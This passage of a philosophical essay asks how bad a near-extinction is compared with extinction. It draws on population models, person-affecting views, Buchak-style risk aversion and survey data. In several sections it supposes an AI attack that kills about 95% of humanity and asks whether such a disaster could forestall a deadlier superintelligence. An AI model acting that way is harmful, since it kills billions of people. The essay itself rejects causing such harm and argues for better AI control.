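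The economists Alexandrie and Eden challenge the assumption that humanity would recover in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023). They compare what three population models predict after a disaster that kills people but leaves land and machines intact. The population grows back if natural resources limit its size, but there is no particular reason to expect this if social norms determine family size. In the third model, a standard economic model of how parents choose how many children to have, the population can stay smaller permanently, sometimes by a larger percentage than the disaster killed.

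Some disasters would destroy people, machines and natural resources in equal proportion. Alexandrie explains that none of the three models predicts a recovery in that case, because the survivors would have as many machines and natural resources per person as before. If a near-extinction of this kind left 410 million people alive, the population would stay at about that level, and humanity would lose 95% of both its present and its future population.

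This seems too pessimistic for a period of a million years or more. The world had roughly 400 million people in the late Middle Ages, and the population has since grown twentyfold. Neither a war nor a pandemic would destroy most of the world's land and minerals. Alexandrie and Eden also urge considerable caution about their estimates, which depend on the causes of population size staying stable far into the future. But their models show that survival doesn't guarantee recovery. The essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* also disagrees with Parfit's emphasis and argues that people who care about the distant future should shift substantial attention from extinction to smaller catastrophes.

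### If only particular people count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody in particular. People who are never born don't lose anything, so Parfit's billion years don't count. The comparison then depends on the deaths, which make near-extinction at least 95% as bad as extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only because of how it happens, from "further-loss views" such as Parfit's.

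The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines everyone alive taking a pill that makes their own life better but leaves them infertile. Nobody dies early, but humanity ends with the present generation. Jeff McMahan thinks this makes the world worse, and that the reason must be that people who could have had good lives never exist. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, agrees that those possible people matter, but argues that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. For example, parents have no duty to have a child, but if they have one, they should make its life go well. On this view, extinction by itself is neither better nor worse than survival.

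Many people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones. This seems to imply that near-extinction could be worse than extinction, because some of the survivors' descendants would be miserable and the happiness of the others would not count in its favor. Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow, using an example with one or two people and a number for how well each life goes.

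| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never born |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If adding a good life is neutral, B is no worse than A. C is better than B, because the same people exist and their total wellbeing is higher and equally shared. So C can't be worse than A, even though the first person is worse off in C and the only other change is an added good life, which is supposedly neutral. Adding a good life can therefore cancel out a harm and, by similar reasoning, a benefit, such as the value of preserving humanity for its own sake. Someone who accepts this neutrality may have to conclude that neither survival nor extinction is better overall.

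Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, defend a position between Parfit's and the person-affecting view. They argue that existence can be good for a person even if it isn't better for them than never existing, and that future people could have claims on us without having the same claims as people alive today. Even if the claims of each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people counted only a millionth as much as a present person's, together they would outweigh the claims of everyone alive now.

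Extinction still matters on a person-affecting view. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that billions of premature deaths would be a vast harm even if unborn people did not count.

### Could survival be worse?

Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, could consider near-extinction worse than extinction, because the survivors and their descendants would go on suffering. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism would favour a weapon that killed everyone painlessly. Mogensen notes that few contemporary philosophers take the theory seriously, and that human extinction wouldn't end the suffering of other animals.

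An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that one could call extinction the least bad outcome if it happened because everybody freely chose not to have children. The victims of an AI attack, by contrast, would die against their will, whether or not anyone else survived.

For people who weigh happiness and suffering equally, the survivors' misery would have to last a very long time to outweigh the good future their survival made possible. If a thousand terrible years were followed by a million good ones, the terrible years would make up only 0.1% of the total, and fewer people would probably be alive during them. Survival would be worse than extinction if conditions never improved, or if suffering counted for much more than happiness.

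Caution about the worst possibilities could also lead to a preference for extinction. Mogensen discusses a theory by Lara Buchak in which a cautious person gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose that the survivors' future has a 60% chance of being good, worth +1, and a 40% chance of being terrible, worth −1, while extinction is worth 0. The ordinary expected value is +0.2, so survival is better. One version of Buchak's rule squares the chance of the good outcome:

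−1 + 2 × 0.6² = −0.28

Under this cautious rule, extinction looks better. Richard Pettigrew argues that people who care only about how good outcomes are, and who are this cautious on behalf of future generations, should prefer extinction. Mogensen disputes both the claim that morality requires such caution and the model behind Pettigrew's conclusion. The example also depends heavily on the 60% figure, since at 80% even the cautious rule gives +0.28.

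### How people answer Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity and one that killed 100% from best to worst. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

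The researchers randomly assigned members of the general public, 1,251 in Britain and 855 in the United States, to five versions of the question. They also gave two of these versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
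|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors recover and the future is wonderful | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues think that participants focused on the victims, which would explain why more of them agreed with Parfit when the victims were zebras or when people became infertile instead of dying, though the American result for infertility was too weak to rule out chance. Reminding participants of the long-term consequences also raised the share who agreed, so some had probably not thought about future generations before the reminder.

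The last version had the largest effect, but it stipulated two of the assumptions in doubt. Participants read a description of a very long future without war, crime or depression, and read that humanity would return to its original size after losing 80% of its people. The answers show that most people accept Parfit's conclusion if they accept those assumptions. Even then, about a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans thought the first step was greater.

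The 80% catastrophe would also leave 1.6 billion people alive, four times the maximum for near-extinction. People might answer differently about a 95% catastrophe, because going from there to extinction would involve fewer deaths but recovery would seem less certain.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer surveys in which between 66% and 70% of participants in the United States and China called extinction within about a century bad, between 6% and 9% called it good, and the rest said neither. Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth among eight social priorities, behind healthcare and education but ahead of transport. The surveys included no questions about near-extinction.

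### When near-extinction is nearly as bad

A simple formula shows how much depends on recovery. Let extinction have a badness of 100%, and let c be the share of that loss that falls on people alive today. The rest is the loss of the future. If near-extinction kills 95% of people and the survivors have a chance q of full recovery, and otherwise lose the whole future, then

badness = 95% × c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)

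| Chance of recovery | Future is almost everything (c near 0) | Present and future count equally (c = ½) | Only present people count (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 0% | 48% | 95% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| 0% | 100% | 98% | 95% |

If almost all value lies in the future, Parfit's second step, from near-extinction to extinction, is a greater loss than the first, from peace to near-extinction, whenever the chance of recovery is above 50%. For the second loss to be ten times as great, the chance of recovery must be at least 91%. If that chance is below about 10%, near-extinction is almost as bad as extinction. If the present and future count equally, the second loss is greater only when the chance of recovery is above 95%.

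Metaculus forecasts a 60.6% chance of returning to 5 billion people by 3000, which would put near-extinction at 39% in the first column. But that treats a return to 5 billion as a full recovery, which it might not be. If survivors had an 80% chance of recovering, but the population after recovery was permanently half what it would otherwise have been, humanity would keep 40% of its future on average, and near-extinction would be 60% as bad as extinction.

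Survivors could also be too few to recover. *'Humanity'*, a philosophical paper on the meaning of extinction, describes a hypothetical case in which one man and one woman can survive and have children but can't rebuild the population. People who object to extinction would probably find this just as troubling, although humanity would technically still exist.

Whether the attacking AI stops or keeps running matters for the same reason. With the invented figures used earlier, the chance of avoiding a permanent loss is 95% if the AI stops and 30% if it keeps running. Near-extinction would then be 5% as bad as extinction in the first case and 70% as bad in the second.

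### A disaster that prevents a worse one

Some people might think a near-extinction caused by a weak AI less bad if it stopped humanity from building a stronger one that would kill everyone. Let r be the chance that a stronger AI would cause extinction without the earlier disaster, and s the chance that one would still do so after the survivors recovered. Counting only the long-term future, near-extinction leaves better prospects if

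q × (1 − s) > 1 − r

| Chance of recovery | Risk r needed if the disaster removes all of it | Risk r needed if the disaster only halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | over 5% | over 10% |
| 80% | over 20% | over 33% |
| 50% | over 50% | over 67% |

Someone who accepts the AI experts' 3% risk of extinction from the 2022 tournament would have reason to prefer the disaster only if the survivors had more than a 97% chance of recovery, even if the disaster removed the whole risk. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with current techniques to kill everyone. If they also thought that people were certain to build one, even a small chance of recovery would be enough for them to prefer the disaster. This arithmetic therefore gives a reason to prefer the disaster mainly to people who already think extinction is likely.

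It also leaves out the people alive today, at least 95% of whom would certainly die in a near-extinction. If they were the only people who counted, near-extinction would be preferable only if a stronger AI would otherwise have more than a 95% chance of killing everyone within their lifetimes.

The benefit is also doubtful, because the disaster might only delay the stronger AI. The survivors' descendants might then build it knowing less about how to make it safe. If they were as likely as we are to build an AI that killed everyone, s would equal r, and the disaster's only benefit would be the delay.

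Near-extinction is also the wrong alternative to compare with extinction if something milder could prevent extinction. A treaty, better safety research or a failed attack that served as a warning might stop a dangerous AI with far less harm. The argument holds only if all of these would fail and a disaster that kills nearly eight billion people would succeed.

Even if near-extinction were less bad than extinction, it wouldn't follow that anyone may cause it or allow it to happen, because, as Mogensen stresses, a ranking of outcomes does not by itself settle what people ought to do. Most moral views forbid killing billions of innocent people as a means to something else. A strict utilitarian also has reason to refuse, because anyone convinced that mass killing is for the best is much more likely to be mistaken than right. Nobody could be sure that the killing would stop at 95%, so an attempt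 to prevent extinction this way might cause it.

In a similar dispute over nuclear weapons, people asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning whether Soviet rule would be worse than nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this question ignored people in other countries and, above all, the effects of nuclear war on future generations. Such effects are a reason to avoid near-extinction as well as extinction.

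People rarely have to choose between preventing near-extinction and preventing extinction. Better control of AI agents, secure laboratories and early detection of new diseases would make a weak AI less likely to kill most of humanity, and would also remove some of the means a stronger AI could use to kill everyone.
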